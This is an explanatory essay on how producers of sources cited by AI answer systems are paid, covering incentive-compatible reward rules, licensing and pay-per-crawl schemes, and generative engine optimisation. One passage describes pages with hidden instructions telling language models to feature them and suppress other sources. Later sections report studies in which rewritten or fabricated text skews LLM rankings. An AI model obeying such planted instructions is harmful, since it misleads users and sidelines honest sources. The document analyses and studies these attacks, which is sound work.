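# Incentive-compatible rewards for the information sources behind AI answers

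## How AI answers use sources, and what a good reward rule must do

An AI answer system takes a question, retrieves relevant documents and writes one reply, usually with links to some of those documents. ChatGPT's web search, Perplexity and the AI Overviews that Google places above its ordinary search results are examples. The documents come from newspapers, public bodies, hobbyists and shops, and each took money or time to produce. How these producers are rewarded, and for what, affects which documents will be available to retrieve in the future.

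Mechanism design, a branch of economics, deals with problems of this kind. A mechanism is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns people's messages into outcomes for them. Andrä and Broll, in *The Nobel Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*, credit this definition to Leonid Hurwicz, who added the idea of incentive compatibility in 1972. Roughly, a rule is incentive-compatible when honesty is in the best interest of the people subject to it. In an answer system, an honest source checks a claim and publishes what the check showed. It is usually cheaper to publish many unchecked pages, or to write for the software that picks the citations.

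### From question to cited reply

Suppose a driver asks whether a bridge is closed on Saturday. A language model first rewrites the question into one or more search queries. In its guide for website owners on generative AI features, Google calls this step "query fan-out" when the model generates several related queries at once. For example, a question about a weedy lawn might set off separate searches on herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. A search index then returns candidate pages, and a ranking puts the best matches first. The model reads text from those pages and writes the reply, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The citations are links to the pages the system presents as support.

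Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data stream behind ChatGPT's website while asking it 80 questions, 20 times each. With GPT-5.5 Instant, an average run issued 1.45 queries, returned about 23 main candidate pages and cited 6.5 pages, including supporting pages attached to a displayed reference. ChatGPT never sent the user's wording to the search engine unchanged. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged 11.8 queries and 73.5 candidates per run but cited only 7.8 pages. Which pages a search finds also depends partly on chance, since 44.5 percent of all the candidate pages that GPT-5.5 Instant found for a question over 20 runs appeared in only one run.

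Retrieval affects whether an AI answer cites a page more than the page's visible properties do. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected daily answers to commercial questions for 90 days, then replayed the questions to see what each engine had searched for. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. Among pages of the same website, retrieval explained 32 percent of the variation in citations, while properties such as a page's length, structure and match to users' questions explained 2.8 percent. A producer who earns only through citations therefore depends on a retrieval step they cannot observe. In 46 percent of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand, no retrieved page supported the mention, and the model was relying on what it had learned in training.

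### What merging does to readers and producers

A reader can skip a bad page in a list of links, but an AI answer combines its sources into one text. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks what to do in Paris today. Three sources report a severe weather alert. Two others promote a new outdoor amusement park and contain hidden instructions telling language models to feature them and suppress the rest. A summariser that follows these instructions may send the user outdoors in a storm and leave the three good sources out of the only text the user reads, however highly they ranked. Few readers will catch the error. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes a large experiment in which reference links raised people's trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong.

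Producers lose something as well, because a reader who is satisfied with the reply has no reason to visit their sites. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited more than 1,000 American Chrome users for two weeks and gave them a browser extension that hid AI Overviews from a random group. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. That is a 38 percent reduction, which a June revision put at 39.8 percent, according to the trade site PPC Land. Hiding the Overviews did not change how satisfied people were with their searches.

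The measured loss for Wikipedia is much smaller. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, found that search visits to English articles fell by about 5 percent relative to the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly did not yet have Overviews in 2024. Their average includes readers outside the United States and searches that triggered no Overview, so it should be lower. Google disputes that there is a loss, arguing that Overviews make searching easier and send people to useful pages through the links. Some history supports this, since Spanish publishers lost traffic when Google News shut down in Spain. But an Overview, unlike a news aggregator, can answer a question without sending the reader to the article, and Agarwal and Sen found no rise in searches that could make up for the missing clicks.

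Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, call the long-run danger cannibalisation. Producers without visitors lose advertising, subscribers, donations and the knowledge that anyone read them. If they publish less, the answer systems run short of material.

A reward rule can compensate producers with money, as some large publishers' licensing deals do, or with exposure, meaning inclusion, citation or prominence in the answer. A payer can choose any amount of money and pay it without changing the answer. Exposure can be adjusted only in a few coarse steps, is limited in a short answer, and changes what the reader learns. Its value also depends on the producer's business. A newspaper gains from a citation only if readers click, whereas a ferry company gains from any answer that tells drivers a nearby bridge is closed.

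That last case is a serious problem for the theory. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) allows rewards in points or status as well as cash, provided that their value to the reporter rises in proportion to the amount and that the reporter has no other stake in what they report. Exposure fits the first condition poorly, and the ferry company does not meet the second.

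### The bridge on Saturday

The claim "the bridge is closed on Saturday" is simple enough to use in calculations. A producer is the person or organisation that publishes a source and chooses its content. Before checking the claim, the producer has a prior belief, which is the probability they assign to the claim being true. A check, such as a phone call to the highways office, gives a signal, "closed" or "open", that only the producer sees and that is sometimes wrong. The check has an effort cost, here 2 cents. The producer then publishes a report, which may differ from the signal.

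The belief after the check is the posterior belief, and Bayes' rule gives its size. If the prior is p, and the check is right with probability a whether the bridge is closed or open, a "closed" signal moves the belief to

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

In Case A, the prior is 30 percent and the check is right 90 percent of the time, so the posterior is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), about 79 percent. In Case B, the surprising claim, the prior is 10 percent and the check is right 70 percent of the time, so the posterior is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), about 21 percent.

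| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior belief that the bridge is closed | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that the check is right | 90% | 70% |
| Chance that the check comes back "closed" | 34% | 34% |
| Belief in closure after a "closed" signal | 79% | 21% |
| Belief in closure after an "open" signal | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Chance of being right by writing "open" unchecked | 70% | 90% |

The checks come back "closed" equally often in both cases, and an "open" signal leads to the same belief in both. The cases differ in how much a "closed" signal should change anyone's belief. In Case B, a producer who gets that signal should still think the bridge is probably open, although closure is now twice as likely as before. The producer could honestly report either the signal, "closed", or the belief, a 21 percent chance of closure, so the designer of a reward rule has to decide which of the two to reward.

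Suppose three producers each have a web page about the bridge. The careful source spends 2 cents on the check and publishes the result. The copier spends nothing and restates what another page already says. The fabricator also spends nothing and invents a report, typically "closed", because a closure draws more readers than an open bridge. If the answer system paid every cited source a flat 5 cents, the careful source would make a profit of 3 cents and the other two would make 5 cents each, and those two could quickly do the same for many more bridges. Google's Local Guides programme had a similar weakness at its launch in 2015. Shnayder and colleagues pointed out that it gave points for the quantity of contributions regardless of quality, with a terabyte of online storage as the prize for 200 points.

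### Three senses of "incentive-compatible"

A producer's strategy specifies whether to check and what to publish after each possible signal. An uninformed strategy, such as always writing "open", produces reports that do not depend on any signal. A set of strategies, one for each producer, is an equilibrium if no producer can expect to gain by changing only their own. A dominant strategy does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other producers do. E(F, G) is a producer's expected reward when that producer plays F and the others play G, and T is honest reporting.

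In the most demanding sense, honesty is best whatever others do: E(T, G) ≥ E(F, G) for every F and G. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, adds a second requirement. If a producer believes that at least one other producer with a related signal is honest, honesty must pay strictly more than any alternative, except a consistent swap of labels ("open" for "closed" and the reverse). Without this requirement, a flat fee would qualify, since it pays the same whatever the producer reports.

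It is easier to build a rule that makes honesty best when others are honest, meaning E(T, T) ≥ E(F, T) for every F. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, but other equilibria may exist, and some may pay better. Suppose that in Case A two producers, whose checks err independently, each earn 20 cents whenever their reports match. If both check and report honestly, they match 82 percent of the time, and each earns 14.4 cents after paying for the check. A producer who skips the check and writes "open" while the partner is honest matches 66 percent of the time and earns 13.2 cents, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if both write "open" every week, they always match and each earns 20 cents.

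Shnayder and colleagues devised a third property, informed truthfulness, to exclude this. It requires E(T, T) ≥ E(F, G) for every F and G, with a strict inequality whenever F or G is uninformed. Because it compares whole groups of producers, the pair who always write "open" must earn less than an honest pair. A rule can have the first property without this one, since, as Kong notes, honesty may be each producer's dominant strategy even when all of them would earn more under some other joint plan.

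The effort of checking limits all of this. Kong's definitions assume that producers already have their signals, as diners do after a meal. When getting a signal takes effort, she observes, it is impossible to induce one producer to make that effort if nobody else does. A rule that scores reports only against one another then has nothing informative to compare each report with.

### Four aims

The designers of an answer system could want accuracy, effort, novelty and resistance to manipulation from its sources. A payment rule can encourage one of these without encouraging the others, though they are easy to treat as one aim because a good local reporter supplies all four.

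Accuracy means that reports turn out to be correct. In Case B, neither signal raises the belief in closure above 50 percent, so the best yes-or-no guess is "open" with or without a check. Someone who writes "open" every week without checking is right 90 percent of the time. The careful source, which spends 2 cents to check and publishes the signal, is right 70 percent of the time. A rule that paid for correct yes-or-no reports would wrongly favor the producer who never checks.

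A reward rule can pay producers for effort, for example on proof that they made a phone call. Five producers could then each spend 2 cents calling the same duty officer on the same morning, and the answer system would get the same information five times.

The missing quality in that case is novelty, meaning information that the other sources do not contain. Google's guide distinguishes a first-hand review from a summary that restates what is available elsewhere. But a fabricated report of a crack in the bridge's third pier also contains something that no other page does, so a rule that rewarded sources only for being different would reward fabrication.

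A rule resists manipulation if a producer can raise the reward only by supplying better information. A rule may seem to meet the other three requirements when every site has a different owner, yet fail this one. For example, if a rule pays for each correct report and does not penalize wrong ones, a producer with two sites can report "closed" on one and "open" on the other and be paid every Saturday, whichever is correct.

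## What sources are paid for today

Several companies that run answer systems already pay some producers. Their programmes differ mainly in what they count, and producers who want to earn more will supply more of whatever is counted. Prebid, an organisation that develops open-source software for advertising auctions, sorted the programmes into four models in a guide for publishers. According to Rijo's (2026) summary of the guide, *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, an AI company can pay for each page its crawler fetches (a crawler is a program that visits and copies web pages), pay for each use of a page, share part of its revenue, or sign a contract with the publisher. When paying per use, the company can count a page when a search returns it, when an answer cites it, or when the company judges that the page shaped the answer.

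### Flat licences

The largest known sums come from direct contracts. Rijo cites a reported five-year agreement, worth more than $250 million, between OpenAI and News Corp, the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*. Condé Nast, the publisher of *Vogue*, recently signed a multi-year licence with Meta (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*).

A flat fee reflects what a publisher could offer or withhold on the day of signing, such as a large archive or a well-known name. After that, nothing the publisher writes changes the fee until renewal. A flat licence pays a newspaper the same amount whether or not its reporter phones the highways office about the bridge. But it also gives the newspaper no reason to publish a thousand extra pages, and the predictable income can help it hire a reporter.

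Most publishers never get such an offer because direct deals go mostly to the largest groups. In October, Pachal thought the big agreements were slowing down (*AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, 2026). Condé Nast's licence, reported a month later, suggests they have not stopped.

Google has avoided large lump-sum deals, but it pays many news publishers for narrower rights. It pays more than 5,500 European publications to display their content in Search, including its AI features, according to Erickson in *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*. Another 2,800 or more partners in 33 countries take part in Google News Showcase. Google also buys extra content rights and special delivery methods from over 200 publications in a newer News AI pilot, which it expanded in October, according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands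 AI Pilot* (2026). Erickson does not say how much Google pays under any of these arrangements.

### Fetches and search appearances

Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20 percent of the web, launched Pay Per Crawl in 2025. Publishers set a price of at least $0.001 per fetch, which can vary by page. Cloudflare bills the AI company, keeps an undisclosed share, and passes the rest to the publisher. According to the Prebid guide, the service was still in closed beta in November 2026, and Cloudflare had not named any crawler that pays through it. Amazon's web hosting business offers a similar service, which AI companies pay for in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows the dollar.

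A publisher can check every charge against its own server logs, while most of the other payment models allow less checking. But the amounts are small. Rijo calculates that a million fetches at the minimum price would bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its share.

The scheme also charges for the wrong event. A crawler that keeps a copy of a page pays once, however many answers the copy later supplies. Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, gives this as Cloudflare's reason for changing the scheme in 2026 and calls crawling "a crude measure of value", since a crawler may also fetch a page repeatedly without anyone using it. Cloudflare estimates that more than half of the traffic from well-behaved crawlers goes to re-fetching unchanged pages. If crawlers paid for all of those visits, more than half of the money would buy nothing new. A producer could also get more paid fetches by publishing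 more pages and making trivial edits to them to draw crawlers back.

Cloudflare is therefore turning Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use, which Conroy describes as an experiment. One partner, the search company Ceramic.ai, pays publishers who opt in whenever their content appears in its search results. Another, You.com, lets software agents buy a specific piece of premium content on demand, without committing in advance.

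Under payment per appearance, a page earns money each time a search ranks it high enough to return it. Producers can earn more by covering more queries, and the Ceramic scheme helps them do this because it reports which queries led to their pages, which snippet appeared and at what average position. A local newspaper might learn from such a report that drivers keep asking about a bridge it has never covered, and send a reporter to look. A business that generates pages automatically could use the same report to produce a page for every query in it, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

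Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace lets publishers set their own terms. *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (February 2026) describes a pilot designed with the Associated Press, Condé Nast, Vox Media and others. AI companies license content for grounding, which means giving a model documents to base its answer on, and Yahoo was among the first outside buyers. Publishers earn according to "delivered value" and receive usage reports, but Microsoft gives no formula for that value. A publisher with information that nobody else has could charge more for it, provided that buyers can recognise such information before they pay. A page that restates common knowledge should sell for very little because it has many substitutes.

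### Citations and shared revenue

Most citations bring a producer exposure but no money. When a citation does bring money, it is usually one of several factors that determine the payment. Guaglione (2026) reported in November, in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, that Yahoo had become the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, which licenses the content of many publishers together. According to the passage of her report that Deck (2026) reproduced in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, the split depends on how much content an AI product uses for grounding, retrieval or display, and on whether the product credits the publisher. A publisher may earn less when a product uses its article only to check a fact.

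Paying per citation would reward far fewer pages than paying per appearance, because ChatGPT finds several times as many pages as it cites. A producer paid per citation earns more by writing pages that a model will cite, and a model can cite a page for reasons unrelated to whether anyone checked it.

In a revenue share, the AI company sets aside part of its income and divides it among publishers according to its own measure of what each contributed. In August 2025 Perplexity announced Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription, and promised publishers 80 percent of the income, divided according to human visits, citations in search answers and use by its software agents. ProRata, a company with its own answer engine, promised publishers half of its revenue, in proportion to its estimate of how much each source contributed to each answer. A publisher's income from a revenue share depends on the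 product's sales, which the publisher hardly affects, and on its share of the measured contributions, which it can raise by being counted more often or by publishing more.

### One reported article against a thousand cheap pages

Suppose a reporter spends a day reading the bridge's inspection records and calling the highways office, then publishes an article explaining why the bridge will close and on which Saturdays. The article costs $300 to produce. A competitor uses a language model to report that each of a thousand bridges is open, with one page per bridge, and checks none of them. Each page costs 2 cents. Under the odds in Case B, nine out of ten of those pages will be correct.

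Suppose also that the reported article appears in 5,000 answers. The cheap pages together appear in 5,000 as well, but in only 5 each, because few people ask about any one bridge.

| | One reported article | A thousand unchecked pages |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $300 | $20 |
| Appearances | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Income at 1 cent per appearance | $50 | $50 |
| Profit at 1 cent | −$250 | $30 |
| Income at 6 cents per appearance | $300 | $300 |
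| Profit at 6 cents | $0 | $280 |

A page covers its cost when the price per appearance is at least its cost divided by its number of appearances. For the article that is $300 / 5,000, or 6 cents, and for a cheap page it is 2 cents / 5, or 0.4 cents. At any price between the two, the cheap pages make money and the article loses money. Raising the price to 6 cents lets the article break even, but it also pays the competitor fifteen times what the cheap pages cost, which is a strong reason to make more of them. At Cloudflare's minimum of a tenth of a cent per fetch, the article would need 300,000 paid fetches to break even.

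A revenue share has the same weakness, except that the money for the extra pages comes out of the reporter's share. If the company divides a fund of $300 by appearances and the article is the only source, the reporter receives all of it, which just covers the article's cost. When the competitor's thousand pages arrive, each side gets $150. If the competitor then expands to 3,000 pages with 5 appearances each, it receives $225 for a cost of $60, and the reporter receives $75 even though her article is as accurate and as widely used as before.

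These figures assume that cheap pages appear in answers. If the ranking excluded them, they would earn nothing, so a fixed price works only as well as the filter that selects the pages. Letting publishers set different prices for different pages helps less than it seems to, because a copier can restate a published article's findings and sell them at the minimum price.

Music streaming has had this problem for longer. Streaming services typically divide a pool of money according to the number of plays. Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of their streams were fraudulent, meaning that no real person was listening. If that rate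 still held, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks would make up as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams on Deezer.

Listeners mostly did not choose the mass-produced tracks, so volume alone earned little. Deezer is partly responsible, since it labels the tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. Some of the people behind the tracks then faked the streams that Deezer counts. Answer systems that pay for appearances or citations are open to similar fraud, because a producer could use software to ask thousands of questions that only its own pages answer. Payment per fetch is harder to exploit this way, since the company that pays also controls the crawler.

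### Contribution as the platform judges it

Google's AI contribution pilot tries to avoid the trouble with counting by paying for influence. In September 2026, The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* gave the first figure for the pilot's size. Website owners join through Google's Search Console dashboard and can leave at any time. They earn money when their pages contribute significantly to responses in AI Overviews, the conversational search product AI Mode or the Gemini app.

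*Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces Google's help text, which counts a page as contributing if it influences the response while the model is generating it. Pages that confirm facts, or that Google links to after the response is generated, do not count, so a source can have a visible link in an AI Overview and earn nothing from it.

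Suppose the model has retrieved one page reporting that the bridge is closed, and a careful source has called the highways office and published the same thing. Under this definition, if Google's system uses the second page only to confirm the first, the careful source gets no money for the call. The Internet Licensing Collective's lower rate for fact-checking also reduces the reward for confirmation. There is a reasonable argument for both rules, because a copier can repeat a claim without checking it, and paying for agreement would attract many copiers. But independent confirmation is also how a reader or a machine catches a fabricated report, and these rules pay little or nothing for it.

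Paying for influence also favors reports that change the answer. If every other page says "open", one more "open" has no effect on the reply, while a single "closed" may reverse it. Rewarding the "closed" is right when it comes from a careful source with news nobody else has, but a fabricator's "closed" could have just as much influence if it gets through Google's ranking and spam filters.

The platforms argue for this kind of payment on the grounds that more useful sources should earn more. Erickson describes the pilot as a partnership with websites whose content contributes to the "freshness and factuality" of AI responses, and Microsoft reports that premium content improved answers in its own tests of its Copilot assistant. Paying by contribution can also reach small sites that no AI company would negotiate with, and it can avoid paying for pages that a crawler fetched but no answer used.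 In the example above, the article could earn more per appearance than the cheap pages if contribution were judged well enough.

Publishers' main objection is that they cannot see how Google judges the value of their content. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, quoted an executive with knowledge of the pilot who called it "quite black box". Participants see a monthly earnings figure, with some history, but no explanation of how Google calculated it. Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the scheme looked more like legal cover than a meaningful payout. One participating publisher also wanted more transparency but was hopeful, because Google was setting a precedent by paying publishers directly.

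Google's payments to publishers vary widely. *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes The Information's finding that one early participant earns more than $1 million a year and a later one had earned $50,000 to $60,000, while smaller sites had received less than $1,000 over several months. For several small and midsize sites, the payments were less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026) adds that sites on niche subjects with devoted readers, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. That would make sense if Google's measure rewards information with few substitutes, though nobody outside the company can confirm that it does. Several larger publishers have stayed out, hoping for a better offer.

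Google could defend some secrecy because manipulators could use a published formula to learn what to imitate, but secrecy also hurts honest producers. Someone deciding whether to spend 2 cents on a phone call needs to know how the call will affect the payment, and can't tell from a monthly total for a whole site which article earned the money. The Information reports that some publishers in the pilot are already trying to work out what makes content valuable to Google's AI and to adapt theirs to match. They may find that it is careful reporting, or only a certain way of writing.

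An executive at one participating publisher told The Information that Google appeared to be testing a deal in which it uses the content and decides what it is worth. Pachal (2026) makes the same complaint about the wider market in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, arguing that the payment technology now exists but the buyers set the price.

### Payment for accuracy

No programme with published terms pays for accuracy itself. Google comes closest, since Erickson mentions factuality, but its help text bases payment on influence on the response and does not require either the response or the page to be correct. Microsoft's "delivered value" and Ceramic's count of appearances do not require accuracy either. Accuracy may count in Google's undisclosed formula or in the private terms of a flat licence, but producers cannot respond to a reward they don't know exists.

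In its guide on generative AI features, Google tells website owners to check their pages for factual errors and update them when information changes, so that AI responses will represent the content accurately when they link to it. A producer who follows this advice and calls the highways office every Friday spends 2 cents on each call, but no programme's published terms include a higher payment for a page because someone made the call.

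## How producers respond when being cited pays

Producers who earn from citations will try to get more of them, and an industry now sells advice on how to do it. Rewriting content so that answer systems cite it more is called generative engine optimisation (GEO). According to Chen and Koudas, the usual advice is to add question-and-answer blocks, structured data, summary boxes and information about the author. A summary box can help a reader in a hurry, but a producer can add one just as easily to a page that nobody has checked.

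### Improvement, decoration and fabrication

Manipulation here means any change to a source that raises the producer's expected reward without making the answers that use the source more accurate or more useful. Useful effort improves those answers, for example by checking a claim or stating the result clearly enough that neither a reader nor a language model misreads it. Manipulation can be cosmetic, where the producer makes the page look better to the system without changing its information, or it can be fabrication, where the producer publishes a claim without any signal to support it.

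The same edit can be useful or not, depending on where the information came from and what the user asked. Suppose a page says that a bridge closes "for most of Saturday", and the producer adds "from 6 a.m. to 4 p.m." If the producer got the hours from the highways office, this is useful effort, because drivers can plan around the closure. If the producer made them up, it is fabrication, even though the page looks identical. Adding a true statistic can also be manipulation. The number of vehicles that cross the bridge each day would improve an answer about traffic, but it doesn't help someone who wants to cross on Saturday. If the system cites the page in answer to that person's question because figures make it look well researched, the producer gains without improving the answer.

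A confident tone is manipulation when it expresses more confidence than the producer has. In Case B, a producer whose check came back "closed" should still put the chance of closure at only 21 percent. Writing "the bridge will be closed on Saturday" hides that uncertainty, and if the firm wording gets the producer cited, the answer gets worse. Once the highways office has confirmed the closure in writing, the same sentence is accurate, and hedging it would mislead readers.

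"Best of" lists that rank their own author first are harder to judge. Suppose the ferry company publishes "The five best ways to cross the river" and puts its ferry at the top. A visitor to the company's website can see who wrote the list and discount it, but someone reading an AI answer may see only the recommendation. The list contains information if the company compared the routes. Otherwise, any citations it gains come from its format, and it is manipulation even if the ferry happens to be the best choice.

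### When a scoring rule produces real work

An answer system has access to a producer's page, and perhaps to what other sites say about it, but not to the work behind it, such as a phone call to the highways office. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out which kinds of effort a scoring rule can encourage when it can't measure effort directly. In one of its examples, a teacher sees only test and homework scores, which a student can raise by studying, but also by cheating on the test and copying homework answers from the internet.

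In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more features, which the evaluator can observe. The evaluator chooses a rule that turns the features into a score and never lowers the score when a feature rises. The person then picks the mix of actions that scores best.

For example, suppose an answer system observes how specific a page is and how often other sites mention it, and an hour of work adds the following:

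| One hour spent on | Specificity | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the closure and reporting it | 2 | 2 |
| Inventing details | 3 | 0 |
| Arranging mentions on other sites | 0 | 3 |

Producers earn the most by inventing details if the system rewards only specificity, and by arranging mentions if it rewards only mentions. If it adds the two features together, an hour of checking earns 4 points, while an hour of inventing details or arranging mentions earns 3. Checking earns more because it raises both features, even though it isn't the most efficient way to raise either one.

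In general, whether a rule can encourage checking depends on how long the quickest way to fake the results of checking takes. To match an hour of checking on both features, a producer needs 40 minutes of inventing and 40 minutes of arranging mentions. Because this total of 80 minutes is more than an hour, some weighting of the features makes checking the best use of the producer's time. If faking took less than an hour, no rule of this kind could do so, because the producer could fake the same features and use the time left over to raise them further. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that a weighted sum works wherever a more complicated rule would.

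Language models make faking faster. Suppose the system scores sources on specificity and mentions, and an hour of checking facts adds 2 to each. An hour of inventing details with a language model adds 10 to specificity, and an hour of arranging mentions adds 3 to mentions. A producer can then match an hour of checking with 12 minutes of inventing and 40 minutes of arranging mentions, 52 minutes in all. No weights can make checking the most rewarding use of time, because discouraging inventing requires weighting mentions at least four times as heavily as specificity, while discouraging arranged mentions requires weighting them at most twice as heavily. The designer would need another feature that only checking can raise, such as getting details right more often than guessing allows.

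Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that keeping a rule secret favors insiders who know how it works, and that people learn about the rule anyway by watching its decisions. This is a problem for Google's undisclosed measure of contribution, which publishers in its pilot are already trying to work out. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this kind of model to people who do not fully understand the rule or how their effort affects the features it uses.

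The original model also assumes that the designer knows how much each kind of effort changes each feature. Nobody knows this in advance for a language model's choice of citations, so researchers have measured it by rewriting pages and seeing how the citations change.

### What rewriting gains

Early results were encouraging for producers. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023; published at KDD 2024) gave its name to the practice of rewriting pages to make them more visible in AI answers. For each question, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write an answer with citations from the top five Google results. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages using one of nine tactics, and generated the answer again. They mainly measured visibility by a page's share of the words in the answer, giving more weight to earlier sentences.

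An unaltered page had a visibility of 19.3 percent. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2, adding statistics to 25.2 and citing sources to 24.6. Stuffing the page with keywords from the question lowered it to 17.7. A more authoritative tone raised it to 21.3, which the researchers did not consider a significant improvement. Adding statistics helped less on Perplexity, where it raised visibility from 24.1 to 26.2.

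"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" gives the example of a page arguing that robots disrupt work more than they destroy lives. The rewrite added that robotic involvement had risen by "a staggering 70%" in a decade, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5 percent. Nothing in the original passage supports the 70 percent figure. The paper describes its example rewrites as adding no substantial new information, so at best the gains came from changes in presentation.

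Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *C-SEO Bench*. They tested similar tactics on more than 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents, covering product recommendations and factual questions, and measured how early the answer cited the rewritten page. Only 3 of 54 combinations of tactic and subject gave a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, all of them in product recommendations, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding statistics moved a page down by about half a place on ordinary web questions. Putting the page first among the documents given to the model moved it up by 0.87 places, and by 2.77 for retail products.

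The two studies conflict less than they seem, because a model can write more about a page without citing it earlier. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) also distinguishes between a system choosing a page as a source and the page contributing language, evidence or facts to the answer. It reports that the breadth and depth of citation diverged sharply across 602 prompts. A producer therefore has to know which of these events pays before choosing a tactic.

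Both experiments used models that are now old. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, tested newer systems on published pages. They invented 80 brands and gave each one six products with identical specifications and prices within 0.2 percent of each other. They kept the original description and reviews for one product and rewrote the text for the other five using different GEO methods. They then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok links to the pages and asked them to rank the products.

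A method called CORE repeatedly revises a product's text in response to the rankings it gets. The product with CORE's text ranked first for 76.3 percent of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5 percent on Grok and 66.3 percent on Gemini. The product with the original text ranked first for 2.5 percent on ChatGPT, none on Grok and 10 percent on Gemini. Random ranking would put each product first about 17 percent of the time. The products were essentially the same, so the rewriting added no true information that would justify the difference.

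The result is limited because CORE had learned from ChatGPT's own rankings and the systems received the links directly. The pages therefore skipped retrieval, which explained far more of the variation in citations than page properties did in Chen and Koudas's data. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same text without web access, ranked the originals higher and put CORE's products near the bottom, so a rewrite tuned to one system can lower a product's ranking on another. Link order also changed CORE's share of first places, which on ChatGPT with equal prices was 73.8 percent in one order and 93.8 percent in the reverse order.

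Kong and colleagues also had a verification model check every number in the descriptions against the specifications. It flagged all 80 descriptions produced by the "add statistics" method, whose instructions permitted hypothetical data. One claimed an "18% improvement in heat retention". When the researchers moved flagged products to the bottom of the rankings, the method lost all its first places. CORE's position improved slightly, because only one of its 80 descriptions was flagged. The check did not cover reviews or claims without numbers, so CORE's products could have won through better presentation or through unsupported praise.

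*From Experience to Skill* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a GEO system that rejects rewrites whose meaning strays too far from the original page. This keeps rewrites from adding invented figures to an honest page, but it does not remove fabrications that were already in the original.

### When everyone does it

When one page gains a larger share of an AI answer, other pages lose share. Puerto and colleagues tested this by applying the same tactic to between one and ten documents. The first documents to use it gained the most. The average gain fell as more documents used it, and approached zero when all ten did.

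*Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how rewriting by rivals affects a page's visibility in AI answers. With five pages per question and no rewriting, a page had a visibility of about 20. An untouched page averaged 18 across settings in which up to four rivals rewrote theirs. When all four rivals were rewriting, a page that used only one tactic also ended up below 20, though not rewriting would usually have been worse. Each producer therefore has a reason to rewrite, but when all of them do, the five pages still share one answer. Unless the rewriting helps readers, the effort is wasted.

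Their own method, which looks at rival pages before choosing a combination of 15 tactics, did much better, with an average visibility of 29.9 under competition. But competing this way can make answers less faithful to the original pages. A language model graded the answers' faithfulness at 8.29 without rewriting and 4.90 with the new method. The researchers reply that this grade also penalises true additions. Their instructions forbade invented quotations and figures, so some of the drop may come from true additions, but the grade doesn't measure how much.

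### When competing publishers settle down

Producers in a race like this might eventually stop changing their pages, or they might keep changing them forever. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game. Each publisher's document is a point in a space where nearby points have similar content. The platform averages the k documents closest to the question, and may mix in the model's own knowledge to form the answer. Publishers receive attribution according to how close their documents are to that answer, and are penalized for moving away from what they originally wrote. They take turns making any change that leaves them better off. Play stops if it reaches an equilibrium, where no publisher can gain by changing only its own document.

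Whether the competition settles depends on how the platform divides attribution. If the closest document gets all of it, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two publishers keep revising their pages to get closer to the answer than each other. When further revision is no longer worth it, one gives up and goes back to its original page. The winner can then move back toward its own original page and still win, which makes it worthwhile for the loser to compete again, and the cycle restarts. In simulations with five publishers, play under this rule almost never settled within 1,000 rounds.

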